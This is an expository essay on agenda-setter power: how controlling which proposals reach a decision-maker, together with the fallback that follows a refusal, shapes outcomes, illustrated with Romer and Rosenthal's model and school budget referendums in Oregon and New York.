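# Agenda-setter power: how whoever drafts the options can steer the person who decides

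## Who proposes, who decides, and what happens after a refusal

Agenda-setter power is the influence over a decision that comes from controlling which proposals reach the person or body that makes it. The standard example is school finance in the United States. A superintendent writes next year's budget, and the residents of the district can approve or reject it but cannot substitute a different figure. If they reject it, the schools get whatever the law provides, which may be last year's money or nothing. A resident who wants a somewhat smaller budget cannot vote for one, and voting no may leave the schools with far less than she wants. A superintendent who foresees this can ask for more than most residents would have chosen and still win the vote.

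Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, built the model of this situation that later work starts from. By a count they cite, twenty-two American states at the time required referendums on local school taxes and budgets. The same structure appears outside schools, and outside voting. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, point to prosecutors, who choose the charges on which a jury may convict, and to estate agents, who recommend a house to a client who then decides whether to make an offer. Congress sends bills to a President who can veto them. A search committee proposes a candidate, and the organisation decides whether to hire them.

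In each case, the principal is the person or body with the final say, who can accept or reject a proposal. The setter controls which proposals reach the principal (many papers use "agenda setter" or "proposer"). The fallback is what happens if the principal rejects the proposal; economists and political scientists also call this the "status quo" or "reversion". In the school case, the residents are the principal, the superintendent is the setter, and the fallback is last year's budget or zero.

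### A decision on a line from 0 to 100

The possible school budgets can be placed on a line from 0, which means no spending, to 100, the most the district could raise. A resident's ideal point is the budget she likes best, say 50. Her preferences are single-peaked if she likes a budget less the further it lies from 50 in either direction, so that she prefers 60 to 70 and 40 to 30. Single-peaked preferences don't determine how she compares budgets on opposite sides of 50. If she minds cuts more than taxes, she may well prefer 65 to 40, although 40 is closer to her ideal. Worked examples usually assume symmetry, so that only the distance from the ideal point counts.

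Romer and Rosenthal derive the single peak from a household's trade-off. More money for schools means higher taxes and less to spend at home, and past some point the extra school spending isn't worth it. They add that the assumption is likely to hold where there are few private or parochial schools. A parent with a private school nearby might most prefer a budget of 80, then a budget of 0, because taxes would be low and her child would go private. She might like a budget of 40 least, because she would pay more in taxes for a school she still wouldn't use. Her preferences have two peaks, so much of the simple theory fails for her.

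The acceptance set is all the outcomes that the principal likes at least as much as the fallback. If the fallback is 30, the acceptance set for a resident with an ideal point of 50 and symmetric preferences runs from 30 to 70. She is indifferent between 30 and 70 because both are 20 away from her ideal point. Romer and Rosenthal count such a tie as a yes, a convention they call arbitrary and unimportant. If the fallback moves, the acceptance set changes. When the principal is an electorate, each voter has her own acceptance set, and a proposal passes if it falls inside a majority of these sets.

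The setter's power depends heavily on the procedure. Under a closed rule, the principal may only accept or reject the proposal. Under an open rule, the principal or somebody else may amend it or put forward a rival one. The terms come from legislatures, which also use intermediate rules. The US House Rules Committee's *Special Rule Types* places "structured" rules, which allow only specified amendments, between open and closed ones. Outside legislatures, the setter often hands over a menu, a list from which the principal picks one option or none. An estate agent who shows a client four houses instead of one gives the client more choice, but the agent still decides which four the client sees.

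### Advice, veto and the choice of what to put forward

People who talk loosely about "influence over a decision" often run together three different powers.

Advice influences a decision by changing what the principal believes. If an engineer tells the residents that the school roof will not last another winter, they may change their minds about the best budget, perhaps from 50 to 60. They can also ignore the engineer or ask another one.

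A veto is the power to insist on the fallback, so it protects its holder only from outcomes worse than the fallback. The resident at 50 can use her vote to help stop a budget of 75, which lies outside her acceptance set, but she can't use it to get 50. If the superintendent proposes 68, the veto doesn't help her, because she slightly prefers 68 to the fallback of 30.

Proposal power is the power to choose what the principal votes on. It includes the power to keep a matter from coming to a vote at all, which political scientists call gatekeeping. Suppose the residents would like to cut the budget from 30 to 10, but only the superintendent may put a budget on the ballot. The superintendent can keep spending at 30 by proposing nothing. The residents' veto doesn't help them, because they can only use it to reject a proposal.

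The same party often has more than one of these powers, which is part of why they are hard to tell apart. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) observes that in almost every such setting the proposer also tries to persuade the veto player before the decision. In its model, the veto player is unsure of her own ideal point and accepts a proposal only if it lies closer to her best estimate of that point than the fallback does. One result is that the power to propose changes how advice is used. If the superintendent commissions a study, it might show that residents would be better off with less than the fallback. An adviser who wanted more spending but could not make proposals would have reason to hide that finding. The superintendent can publish it, since nobody else can propose a cut. Publishing also helps the superintendent, because in years when no such finding appears, residents can infer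 that their ideal point lies above the fallback and become readier to approve an increase.

Organisations deliberately separate the power to propose from the power to decide. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide any decision into four steps: initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to carry out), implementation, and monitoring. They hypothesise that large corporations, professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits all give initiation and implementation to one set of people and ratification and monitoring to another. The managers who initiate have detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on, but they do not bear most of the gains and losses from their decisions, so somebody else must approve and check their work.

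Fama and Jensen explain persuasively why the split exists, but their four steps don't establish how much protection it gives. A board can refuse a bad plan, but it cannot ratify a good plan that no manager has proposed. If refusal would leave the company in serious trouble, the board may have to approve a plan it thinks mediocre. How much the principal loses this way depends on what happens after a refusal, what each side knows and whether anyone else can propose.

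### From open competition to a monopoly over proposals

The theory of agenda setters grew out of an older result in which setters do not matter. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that when a committee's members have single-peaked preferences, the option its middle member likes best beats every other option in a straight majority vote. Economists call this the median-voter result.

Among five residents with ideal points at 20, 35, 50, 70 and 90, a budget of 50 wins a majority against any alternative. If the alternative is higher, such as 60, the residents at 20, 35 and 50 vote for 50, because the alternative is further above each of their ideal points. If it is lower, such as 45, the residents at 50, 70 and 90 vote for 50.

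This predicts what a committee will do only if somebody proposes 50. Aldrich (2023), in *Duncan Black*, explains that the theorem assumes anybody may propose any alternative at any time and every vote is between two options. The middle option will then come up sooner or later, if only because the middle member proposes it, and no other option can beat it. The resident at 90 can propose 90 but gains nothing by it. Black set aside the question of where proposals come from, writing "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions" (quoted in the forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*). That was a reasonable simplification for a theorem about which motion can beat all the others, but it leaves out everything that gives a setter power.

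The result also requires that options differ along a single dimension. When they differ in two or more respects, such as how much to spend and on which schools, usually no option beats all others by simple majority. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, prove a similar result for that case, but it requires a larger majority for change. Under their conditions, the mean voter's favourite is unbeatable if a challenger needs 64% of the vote. Most of the theory of setters assumes a single dimension, where open competition has a definite outcome and any departure from it is easy to measure.

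The other source is a theory of government departments. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) noted that a government bureau offers a total output in return for a total budget, rather than selling its services by the unit as a shop does. He credited the economist Gordon Tullock with the insight that the bureau can therefore present buyers with an all-or-nothing choice, as some monopolists can. A buyer who pays by the unit can stop when the next unit is not worth its price, and so keeps the net benefit from the earlier ones. But when the only choice is the whole package or nothing, the buyer has to ask whether the package is better than nothing. The seller can therefore add units that are worth less than they cost until they use up the net benefit from the earlier units.

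In Niskanen's numerical example, a competitive industry produces 100 units for 10,000 and leaves consumers with a surplus of 5,000, meaning that the output is worth that much more to them than they pay. A bureau with the same demand and cost curves produces about 167 units on a budget of 19,444 and leaves no surplus. The bureau wastes nothing in the ordinary sense, since its budget only just covers the cost of what it makes, and the entire loss comes from producing too much.

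The influential 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* developed this into a general theory, and Niskanen concluded that most bureaus are too large and grow too fast. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, point out that in the formal model the legislature reveals the most it would pay for each level of output, and the bureau then picks the combination it prefers. No sensible buyer behaves that way, and real legislatures make the final budget decisions. Niskanen explains this behavior later in the book by arguing that legislators who want a lot of a service tend to sit on the committee that oversees it, and that the committee gives the full chamber one budget to accept or reject.

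On that account, as Miller and Moe note, the committee controls the agenda and the bureau does not. In their alternative model, the bureau advises the committee on costs, though its information may be inaccurate. The committee then proposes a budget, which the legislature can veto. Miller and Moe also doubt that committees of enthusiasts are the norm, since studies of budgeting describe the appropriations committees as frugal. These are serious objections to Niskanen's picture of Congress, but they apply much less to a school board that puts a tax proposal to the voters, which Miller and Moe themselves call perhaps the clearest example of a take-it-or-leave-it agenda.

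Romer and Rosenthal studied that case. They kept Black's assumptions of single-peaked preferences and majority rule but removed the voters' freedom to propose. Under open competition, the resident who prefers 50 can vote down a budget of 65 and wait for a better one. When only the superintendent may propose and there is a single vote, the resident must choose between 65 and the fallback.

Romer and Rosenthal's model also assumes that everybody votes, that the setter knows what every voter wants, and that the law fixes the fallback, so the setter cannot change it. The setter wants the largest budget that will pass. They did not mean this as an accusation, since a superintendent, they wrote, may sincerely believe that the service matters to the community. In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (1990) acknowledged that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Much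 of the later work relaxes one of these assumptions at a time to see how much of the setter's power remains.

AI systems have recently become agenda setters too. People ask them to write option papers, draft plans and draw up shortlists, then approve or reject the results. The people deciding usually have every formal right to amend a draft or start again, but someone with little time, or little knowledge of what the system left out, may in practice only be able to accept or reject it.

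## A single take-it-or-leave-it proposal

The simplest version of Romer and Rosenthal's model has one principal, one setter and one vote. The principal's ideal point is p, and the setter's is a, which is higher than p. The setter proposes an outcome x, and the principal either accepts it or gets the fallback, q. Both have symmetric preferences and know p, a and q. In the school district example, the residents count as one principal with an ideal budget of 50, and the superintendent's ideal budget is 90.

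We can solve the model by backward induction, first working out which proposals the principal would accept and then finding which of those the setter likes best. The principal's acceptance set stretches from q to the point equally far from p on the other side, which is 2p − q. With a fallback of 20, that point is 80, so she will accept anything from 20 to 80.

Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, solve the same game for Congress and the President. Leaving aside the power of Congress to override a veto, the answer depends on where the fallback lies:

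- If q is below p, the setter proposes a or 2p − q, whichever is smaller. He wants to go up as far as a, and 2p − q is as far as the principal will follow.
- If q lies between p and a, nothing changes. The setter wants more than q and the principal wants less, so no proposal suits both.
- If q is above a, the setter gets a. Both want less than q, and the principal accepts a because it is closer to her ideal than q is.

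With p = 50 and a = 90, five different fallbacks give these results:

| Fallback | Principal accepts | Outcome | Her distance from 50 if she refuses | Her distance from 50 at the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 90 | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 70 | 30 to 70 | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| 95 | 5 to 95 | 90 | 45 | 40 |

In every row, the outcome lies on the setter's side of the principal's ideal, as far from it as the fallback is, but never beyond the setter's ideal. In symbols, the outcome is p + min(|q − p|, a − p).

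### Who gets the gain

When the fallback is 20, the principal ends up 30 away from her ideal whether she refuses or accepts 80, so she gains nothing by agreeing. The superintendent goes from 70 away to 10 away, a gain of 60.

If each person's gain is how much closer the outcome comes to their ideal, every budget from 50 to 80 produces the same total gain of 60 over the fallback. A budget of 50 gives each side 30, a budget of 65 gives the principal 15 and the superintendent 45, and a budget of 80 gives the superintendent all 60. The principal gains only when the superintendent's ideal falls strictly inside the range of budgets she would accept. This happens with a fallback of 95, and also with a fallback of 0, where she accepts 90 but would have accepted 100.

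Her veto still matters, although she never uses it. The superintendent would impose 90 if she had no veto, but because she has one, he stops at 80 when the fallback is 20 and at 60 when the fallback is 40. Cameron and McCarty conclude that nobody can judge how strong a veto is by counting vetoes, since a setter with full information never makes a proposal he knows will fail.

One way to measure proposal power is to swap the roles. Suppose the residents write the budget and the superintendent can only accept or refuse. With a fallback of 20, they propose 50, and he accepts because 50 is closer to 90 than 20 is. Control of the proposal therefore moves the budget by 30, from 50 to 80. With a fallback of 40, it moves the budget by only 10. More generally, Tsebelis (2002) states in *Veto Players* that who sets the agenda matters less when the set of outcomes that can replace the fallback is smaller.

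Economists still use this division of the line. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) restates the 1978 model with a "congruence region" of policies that both sides prefer to the fallback and a "conflict region" of policies that only the proposer prefers. With a fallback of 20, the conflict region starts at 80. The superintendent's ideal of 90 is in that region, so he has to settle for 80.

How the principal responds when she is indifferent has little effect on the budget. She is indifferent at exactly 80, and in the model she says yes. *A bridge from extensive form games to spatial models* (Lupia 2004) instead assumes that an indifferent voter flips a coin. A proposal of 80 would then fail half the time, so the superintendent would propose slightly less. He would have no best proposal, because he could always get closer to 80, but the budget would still be almost 80.

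The model also leaves open what the setter does when nothing he wants can pass, as with a fallback of 70. Any proposal above 70 loses, so he has no reason to prefer one to another. Lupia notes that if there is a small chance that the principal votes yes by mistake, the setter should propose 90. Cameron and McCarty assume that proposing takes at least a little effort, so he proposes nothing. Either way, the budget stays at 70 unless the principal makes that mistake.

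### Many voters and a setter who wants the largest budget

The 1978 paper has an electorate in place of the single principal, and its setter has no ideal point at which he would stop. Each voter i has a curve V_i(E), which gives her well-being when the budget is E and she has paid her share of the tax. It has a single peak at her ideal budget. The fallback gives her a well-being of u_i. She votes yes if V_i(E) is at least u_i. Write b_i(E) = 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The setter's problem is then:

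maximize E, subject to b_1(E) + b_2(E) + … + b_n(E) > n/2.

In words, he looks for the largest budget that a majority will accept.

For example, five residents with symmetric preferences might have ideal budgets of 20, 35, 50, 70 and 90, with a fallback of 20. The most each will accept is 2p − q, where p is her ideal and q is the fallback, which gives 20, 50, 80, 120 and 160. The last two figures are above the top of the scale, so those residents will accept any budget above the fallback. A budget of 80 gets the votes of the residents at 50, 70 and 90, but a budget of 81 gets only two votes. The superintendent therefore proposes 80, as he would if the resident at 50 were the only voter.

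Romer and Rosenthal prove two propositions about how the approved budget responds to the fallback. Proposition 1 compares a good fallback with a bad one, where no voter prefers the bad one and at least one strictly prefers the good one. The setter can get at least as large a budget approved against the bad fallback as against the good one. Everyone who would vote for the largest budget that can pass against the good fallback likes that budget at least as much as the good fallback, and so at least as much as the bad one. The same majority would therefore approve it against the bad fallback, and the setter may be able to go higher. The argument depends only on how much voters like each fallback, not on how much money it involves.

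Often, though, voters disagree about which fallback is worse. The resident with an ideal of 20 prefers a fallback of 20 to one of 40, while the resident at 70 prefers 40. Proposition 2 covers this case when the fallbacks are ordinary budgets, paid for by the same taxes as the proposals, and both lie below the median voter's ideal. The lower fallback again leads to an approved budget at least as large as the higher fallback would.

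The proof assumes that each voter's preferences have a single peak. A voter who supports 60 against a fallback of 40 will then also support it against a fallback of 20. With a single peak, the middle one of three budgets cannot be the one she likes least, and she likes 60 at least as much as 40, so she must like 20 least. Lowering the fallback therefore never loses the setter a vote for a given increase, and any increase that passes against 40 also passes against 20. Lowering it may also win him votes. A resident with an ideal of 45, for example, opposes 60 when the fallback is 40 but supports it when the fallback is 20.

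The proof depends on single-peaked preferences, which the parent with a private school nearby doesn't have. She likes 80 best, then 0, and 40 least, so she may well support 60 against a fallback of 40 but oppose it against a fallback of 0. With enough parents like her in the district, a lower fallback could mean a smaller budget.

Both propositions concern fallbacks low enough that the setter can win a larger budget. If the fallback is at or above the median voter's ideal, every voter whose ideal is at or below the median opposes any increase, so the setter's best option is to keep the fallback budget.

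### The old bridge

When residents have symmetric preferences, the one with the middle ideal decides the outcome. Romer and Rosenthal use an example about a bridge to show that replacing an electorate with its median voter can give the wrong result when preferences aren't symmetric.

A highway department wants to replace an old bridge, which requires demolishing it and funding the new one with a special tax. The department proposes a sum, and three voters approve or reject it by majority. If they reject it, they keep the old bridge and pay no special tax. The voters agree about how good the old bridge is, but differ in how much they would like to spend on a new one and in how quickly their support falls as spending rises above that amount.

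The original example is a diagram of three curves without numbers. The table below uses made-up numbers to show the first part of its pattern. Voter 1's ideal spending level is 40, voter 2's is 55 and voter 3's is 70.

| Old bridge | Most voter 1 accepts | Most voter 2 accepts | Most voter 3 accepts | Approved sum | Decisive voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 130 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 2 |
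| Worn | 88 | 92 | 76 | 88 | 1 |
| Serviceable | 60 | 80 | 74 | 74 | 3 |

The department needs two votes, so it can go up to the second-highest of the three limits. Voter 1 would like a modest bridge but doesn't much mind overspending, so when the old bridge is dangerous she will accept almost any proposal. Her limit falls quickly as the old bridge improves. Voter 3 wants the most expensive bridge, but she dislikes going beyond her ideal and her limit hardly moves. In the original diagram, as the old bridge improves further, voter 2 becomes decisive again, then voter 1, until the old bridge is so good that no replacement can pass.

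The voter who matters to the setter is the one with the middle limit, who need not be the one with the middle ideal. Among the five school residents, these were the same person only because 2p − q rises with p, which puts the limits in the same order as the ideals. Romer and Rosenthal therefore call it misleading to give the middle-demand group the critical role that Niskanen and others gave it. When they are different people, a setter who tailored the proposal to the voter with the middle ideal would propose too little or lose the vote. An outsider deciding whose mind to change would also pick the wrong person by looking for the middle ideal.

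In every row, all three voters would prefer a cheaper bridge to the one they approve. With open competition, the outcome would be 55 in each row, because voter 2's ideal beats any other new bridge and a majority also prefers it to the old one. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also gives one best size for the new bridge, whatever the state of the old one, provided the replacement is worth building. Under the department's control, the sum falls from 100 to 74 only because the threat of being left with the old bridge gets weaker.

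Romer and Rosenthal do find one advantage in having the department as the only setter. If the old bridge is somewhat better than serviceable, voters 1 and 3 may both prefer it to voter 2's bridge, which is too expensive for voter 1 and too small for voter 3, and together they can defeat voter 2's bridge. Some other proposal may beat the old bridge but lose to voter 2's. In that case each of the three options loses to another, and open competition never reaches a decision. A single setter always produces one, though this is a small advantage if every voter thinks the bridge too expensive.

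The analysis changes little if the setter has an ideal of his or her own. Suppose voter 3 controls the agenda, as the community member most interested in bridges might. In all three rows a sum above 70 would pass, so her ideal of 70 would pass too, and she proposes it. Her ideal caps the earlier solution, just as the superintendent's 90 did.

### Two issues in one proposal

Proposals often differ in more than one respect. Suppose the town votes on a package of school spending and road spending, each from 0 to 100. The principal's ideal is 50 on each, or (50, 50), the setter's is (90, 80), and the fallback is (20, 50). If the principal cares only about straight-line distance from her ideal, her acceptance set is a disc of radius 30 centred on that ideal, with the fallback on its edge.

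The setter proposes the point of the disc nearest his own ideal, as *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) shows with a diagram of two veto players. That point is where a straight line from the principal's ideal to the setter's crosses the edge of the disc. The two ideals are 50 apart and the disc's radius is 30, so the setter goes three-fifths of the way and proposes (74, 68). He follows the same rule as in the one-dimensional case and again gets the whole gain. The outcome is still 30 from the principal's ideal, but its distance from the setter's falls from about 76 to 20.

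The second issue does change one result. When there was only one issue, any fallback between the two ideals was stuck. Now a fallback is stuck only if it lies exactly on the straight line between the ideals, which will rarely happen. If the fallback is (70, 50), a vote on schools alone would leave spending at 70, because the principal wants less and the setter wants more. If the package also includes roads, the setter can offer (66, 62). He gives up 4 on schools and gains 12 on roads, which moves him from about 36 to 30 away from his ideal. The principal remains 20 away from hers, so the whole gain from bundling goes to the setter.

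Cameron and McCarty expect most of the simple predictions to survive in several dimensions if each side is a single actor. An assembly is harder to analyse because its majorities may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tsebelis argues that a large assembly can still be treated as roughly one person near its centre, with a slightly larger disc. That seems a fair approximation for a single proposal, but a much less reliable one if the setter can make several in a row. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, prove that with three or more dimensions, a setter with enough rounds of proposals can almost always get exactly what she wants from a majority.

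### What each assumption does

Ali, Kartik and Kleiner's *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2023) singles out two assumptions of the 1978 model that many applications ought to relax: the setter knows the principal's preferences, and he makes only one proposal. The result also requires that no one can amend the proposal, that the setter can't change the fallback, and that he suffers no penalty for asking too much.

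The ban on amendments limits the principal to choosing between x and q. If any resident could amend 80 to 50, the amendment would win and the final vote would be between 50 and 20. The ban also keeps the budget at 70 when the fallback is 70, since the residents would vote for 50 if anyone proposed it. If the superintendent had to accept amendments but could still keep the budget off the ballot, this gatekeeping would be his only power. He would hold a vote when the fallback was 20, because he prefers 50 to 20, but not when it was 70.

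If the setter can make only one proposal, a refusal always leads to q. A resident who expected an offer of 60 after voting down 80 would compare 80 with 60 and vote no. But *Rethinking Political Bargaining* (Primo 2002) finds that the outcome is the same when a single proposer can make any number of proposals, however patient the two sides are. Suppose there are two rounds. In the last one, the setter has no reason to offer less than 80, and 80 leaves the principal no better off than the fallback. She therefore gains nothing by waiting and may as well accept 80 at once. With more rounds, the same reasoning applies to each earlier one. The limit therefore matters much less than it seems to, as long as the other assumptions hold and the principal has no private information.

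Because the setter knows the principal's preferences, he can propose the edge of her acceptance set without being rejected. If her ideal were 49 when he thought it was 50, the edge would be at 78, so she would reject his proposal of 80 and he would be left with 20. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) examines a related problem, in which the setter doesn't know which voters will turn out.

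The formula treats the fallback as fixed. If the superintendent could choose it, he would set it at 10 or lower and get 90. With a fallback of 0, he would get 90 from any principal whose ideal was 45 or more, so her preferences would hardly constrain him.

A refusal is also final in the model. In Cameron and McCarty's full version, Congress can override the President, so its bill needs the consent of either the President or the legislator whose vote decides an override. Suppose the President's ideal is 50, the decisive legislator's is 60, Congress's is 90 and the fallback is 20. The President accepts bills up to 80 and the legislator up to 100, so Congress can pass its ideal bill over the President's veto.

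Finally, the setter cares only about the outcome of this one vote. Otherwise he might propose only 70 to avoid making enemies. An elected school board may not fit this assumption, because voters can remove its members. Romer and Rosenthal reply in a note that running for a board takes time and money, so the people who run tend to want high spending, and a board member may have little to fear from a challenger who wants less. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it. They add that a board might limit its demands to protect its chances of re-election, which would cap its proposal just as an ideal point would.

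The principal must also have no wish to punish the setter by refusing. This may be the weakest point in the model, because at 80 she loses nothing by refusing, so the slightest resentment would change her vote. Cameron and McCarty compare the model to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. In experiments, proposers typically ask for less than the theory predicts, and responders sometimes reject low offers that the theory predicts they will accept. The comparison holds only where the setter pushes the principal to the edge of her acceptance set. The ultimatum game has no counterpart to a fallback of 70, where no agreement is possible, or to a fallback of 95, where the setter gets his ideal and the principal also gains.

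## The fallback and how it sets the setter's power

The model predicts that a worse fallback leads to a larger approved budget, as long as the fallback lies below the principal's ideal. Under open competition, the fallback would make no difference. The common-sense prediction is that a school board allowed to spend more without asking anybody will probably spend more. Researchers can therefore compare districts to see whether budgets fall, stay level or rise as the fallback improves.

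Romer and Rosenthal point out that a large majority of voters may be better off when the setter can impose some tax without their approval than when he needs approval for every tax. A superintendent who can spend 40 without approval ends up with 60. If he needs approval for any spending, the fallback is 0 and he gets 90. The stricter-looking rule leads to higher spending because residents who refuse all taxes also get no schools.

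A fallback somewhat above the principal's ideal stays in place, so fallbacks of 45 and 55 both lead to a budget of 55. A study that pooled districts with fallbacks above and below the ideal could find no relationship between fallback and budget, even if every superintendent behaved exactly as the model describes.

### Oregon's 1916 tax bases

A fair test needs districts whose fallbacks differ for reasons that have nothing to do with what residents and officials want now. Romer and Rosenthal proposed Oregon, where a school district could levy a certain amount each year without a vote and needed approval for anything more. Simplifying somewhat, they give that amount as

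fallback in year t = base × 1.06^(t − 1916),

where the base depends on what the district spent in 1916. By 1971 the formula allowed about 25 times the base. Some districts could run their schools on that, but many had so small a base that their fallback was at or near zero. No superintendent in 1971 could do anything about the spending decisions of 1916.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 Oregon districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They adjusted for family income, students per family, and the tax a typical household would pay for an extra dollar per student. Their equation also allows for a threshold below which a district can't open its schools. Below that threshold, the exact fallback shouldn't matter, since $50 and $150 per student would both leave the schools closed.

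They estimated from the data that the threshold was $211 per student, when the average first proposal was $957. Proposals were 14.3% higher in districts just below the threshold than just above it, an estimate nearly three times its standard error. The threat was real, since schools in a few districts stayed closed for several months after voters refused a budget.

Above the threshold, the results fit the simple model less well, because proposals rose with the fallback, by about 1.8% for every 10% increase. On these estimates, a district with a fallback of twice the threshold would propose about as much as one just below it. Ladha and colleagues had not predicted a direction here, because the theory gives no clear answer once the setter is unsure who will turn out to vote. Districts that spent freely in 1916 may also still have had residents who cared a lot about schools. Either way, the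 1971 data show that a threat to close the schools was worth roughly 14% to the setter, but they don't show budgets falling steadily as the fallback improves, as the simple model predicts they should.

Some districts, usually including Portland, had fallbacks so high that their boards held no vote. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley 1987) reports that these districts as a group spent over 99% of what the law let them spend. The model predicts this when the fallback is above the median voter's ideal. Boards trying to give the median resident her preferred budget would presumably have spent less than the legal maximum more often.

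### What Oregon's voters thought would happen

A fallback affects votes only through what voters believe about it. Oregon's districts also received state grants averaging $229 per student, which they kept whether or not the budget passed. Ladha and colleagues estimate that voters behaved as if about 97% of this money did not exist. As a result, each extra dollar of aid raised school spending by a dollar and did not lower local taxes, so the grants raised proposed spending by roughly 30%.

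The same ignorance made the fallback look worse than it was. The average grant alone was larger than the $211 threshold, so voters who knew about the grants would have placed nearly every district above it. On this account, the superintendent in many districts got the extra 14.3% from a threat that better-informed voters would have discounted. But $211 is less than a quarter of the average proposal, and it's hard to believe it would keep a school open for a full year. The threshold may be better understood as the point at which voters' behavior changed than as the cost of opening the schools.

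Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied Oregon districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986. Their results support the earlier Oregon finding about threats, since large districts relied on inadequate tax bases and implicit threats of closure to get more spending than the median voter wanted. But those districts also used state aid to replace local property taxes almost dollar for dollar, whereas the earlier study had found no replacement at all. Voters' unawareness of state aid may therefore have been limited to the early 1970s, or to smaller districts.

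### After a refusal

All 111 districts in the 1971 sample eventually passed a budget, 69 of them on the first vote, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth. Most of the 42 boards that lost the first vote conceded little before the second. Of these boards, 16 proposed the same budget again, 3 asked for slightly more, and 23 made cuts, only 10 of which exceeded 2%.

Ladha and colleagues tested whether boards learned from the size of a defeat and found no clear sign of it, though 42 cases are too few to settle the matter. They suspect that the voters changed instead. Turnout tended to rise in later votes, and the number of No votes sometimes fell even as turnout rose, which suggests that some opponents switched sides as closure came nearer. They cite a 1977 study by Rubinfeld of a Michigan district that rejected a budget and then passed an identical one, mainly because more women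 with school-age children voted the second time. If this is right, a first refusal can help the setter by making the fallback vivid to people who had stayed at home.

### Did low-fallback districts differ in other ways?

Today's officials can't change the fallback set by the 1916 formula, but districts' fallbacks still aren't random. A district with a tiny base may have been farmland in 1916 and a suburb full of young families by 1971. Those families might want large school budgets whatever the fallback, which would produce the predicted pattern even without agenda power. Adjusting for income, tax cost and students per family partly addresses this problem. A jump in proposals at one fallback level is also harder to explain by gradual differences between communities, although the researchers estimated the location of the jump from the same data.

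A change in the law provided a better test. From 1987 to 1990 Oregon had a "safety net" that set the fallback at no less than the previous year's spending in dollars. Districts that had long faced the threat of closure no longer did, while their 1916 bases and most of their residents stayed the same. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) found that the safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by using the fallback as a threat. Permanent differences between districts can't easily explain that, though another statewide change in those years might explain part of it. Together with the 1971 and 1981–86 results, this finding is fairly strong evidence that the threat of closure raised school spending in Oregon.

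The model also suggests that such a rule would remove the threat but leave in place much of the extra spending residents had already approved because of it. Suppose a resident whose ideal budget is 50 has already approved 80 under the old threat. Under the safety net, 80 becomes the new fallback, and the budget stays there until inflation erodes it, because the superintendent won't propose a cut.

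### New York's gentler fallback

In New York, a district that lost its budget vote could adopt a "contingency" budget that covered teachers, administrators and other ordinary expenses, though the district might have to drop extras such as sports matches against other schools. A fallback this close to normal operation should give the setter much less power than a closed school does.

Romer and colleagues studied 544 New York districts outside the cities in 1975–76. They could not measure what the contingency budget would have been in districts that never adopted one, so they could not directly check whether lower fallbacks led to higher spending. Instead, they used the votes to infer what the setters were aiming for.

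Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the fallback is 20 and residents have symmetric preferences. If the superintendent proposes 50, everyone whose ideal is above 35 votes yes, because 35 is halfway between the two budgets. If he proposes 80, only those with ideals above 50 vote yes, which is about half the town. A superintendent who proposes the largest budget he can pass should therefore expect a close vote, while one who proposes what the median resident wants should usually win comfortably.

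| Students in district | Districts | Average Yes, first vote | Share losing first vote | Average Yes, second vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3,000 | 362 | 63.9% | 21% | 51.4% |
| 3,000 to 6,000 | 111 | 55.0% | 31% | 50.8% |
| Over 6,000 | 71 | 49.9% | 46% | 48.1% |

Large districts got almost exactly the vote that a budget-maximizing setter would get, while small districts' results looked much more like those of a setter who serves the median voter. Only districts that lost a first vote held a second, and those second votes were close in districts of every size. A superintendent who had aimed for the median resident's ideal and misjudged it should have been able to correct the mistake and win the second vote easily. Romer and colleagues suggest that the setters in districts that lost their first vote had mostly decided to play "hardball".

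A less suspicious explanation for the first-vote figures is that residents of large districts probably differ more in what they want, so even the median resident's favorite budget would win by less. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley conclude from their own estimates that this variety accounts for most of the effect of district size. The difference in spending is also modest. Other things being equal, a district with 10,000 students would spend 9.6% more per student than one with 1,000. But they argue that variety alone could bring the average vote in large districts down to 50% only if the fallbacks there were also very close to the median resident's ideal. That is reasonable, but New York's contingency budgets were generous enough that the fallbacks might have been that close. The New York results are suggestive about setters' motives, but they are much weaker evidence than Oregon's about the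 effect of the fallback.

The results do fit the model in another way. In New York, 142 districts lost their first vote and 60 ended up on a contingency budget, whereas all 42 Oregon districts that lost a first vote eventually passed a budget. New York residents could keep voting no without closing the schools. Yet the 60 districts on contingency spent about as much as the others. This neither supports nor counts against the model, in which fallbacks of 45 and 55 both lead to a budget of 55.

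New York has since tightened its fallback. According to the Empire Center, a think tank in the state, the law that caps property taxes also freezes a district's tax levy at the previous year's level if its budget doesn't win a majority. A budget that exceeds the cap needs 60% of the vote. Using their 1975–76 estimates, Romer and colleagues had simulated a 60% requirement for all budgets and found that it would lower average spending per student by about 5%. The biggest cut, 17%, would be in a large district whose budget had won only 45% of the vote.

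Refusals on this scale are not unusual. Newman (1990), in *N.J. Voters Resoundingly Reject Property-Tax Hikes*, reported that New Jersey voters had just turned down 267 of 553 school budgets, the highest share since 1976. Superintendents in all three states must often have misjudged their voters or gambled on the turnout.

### Zero-base budgeting

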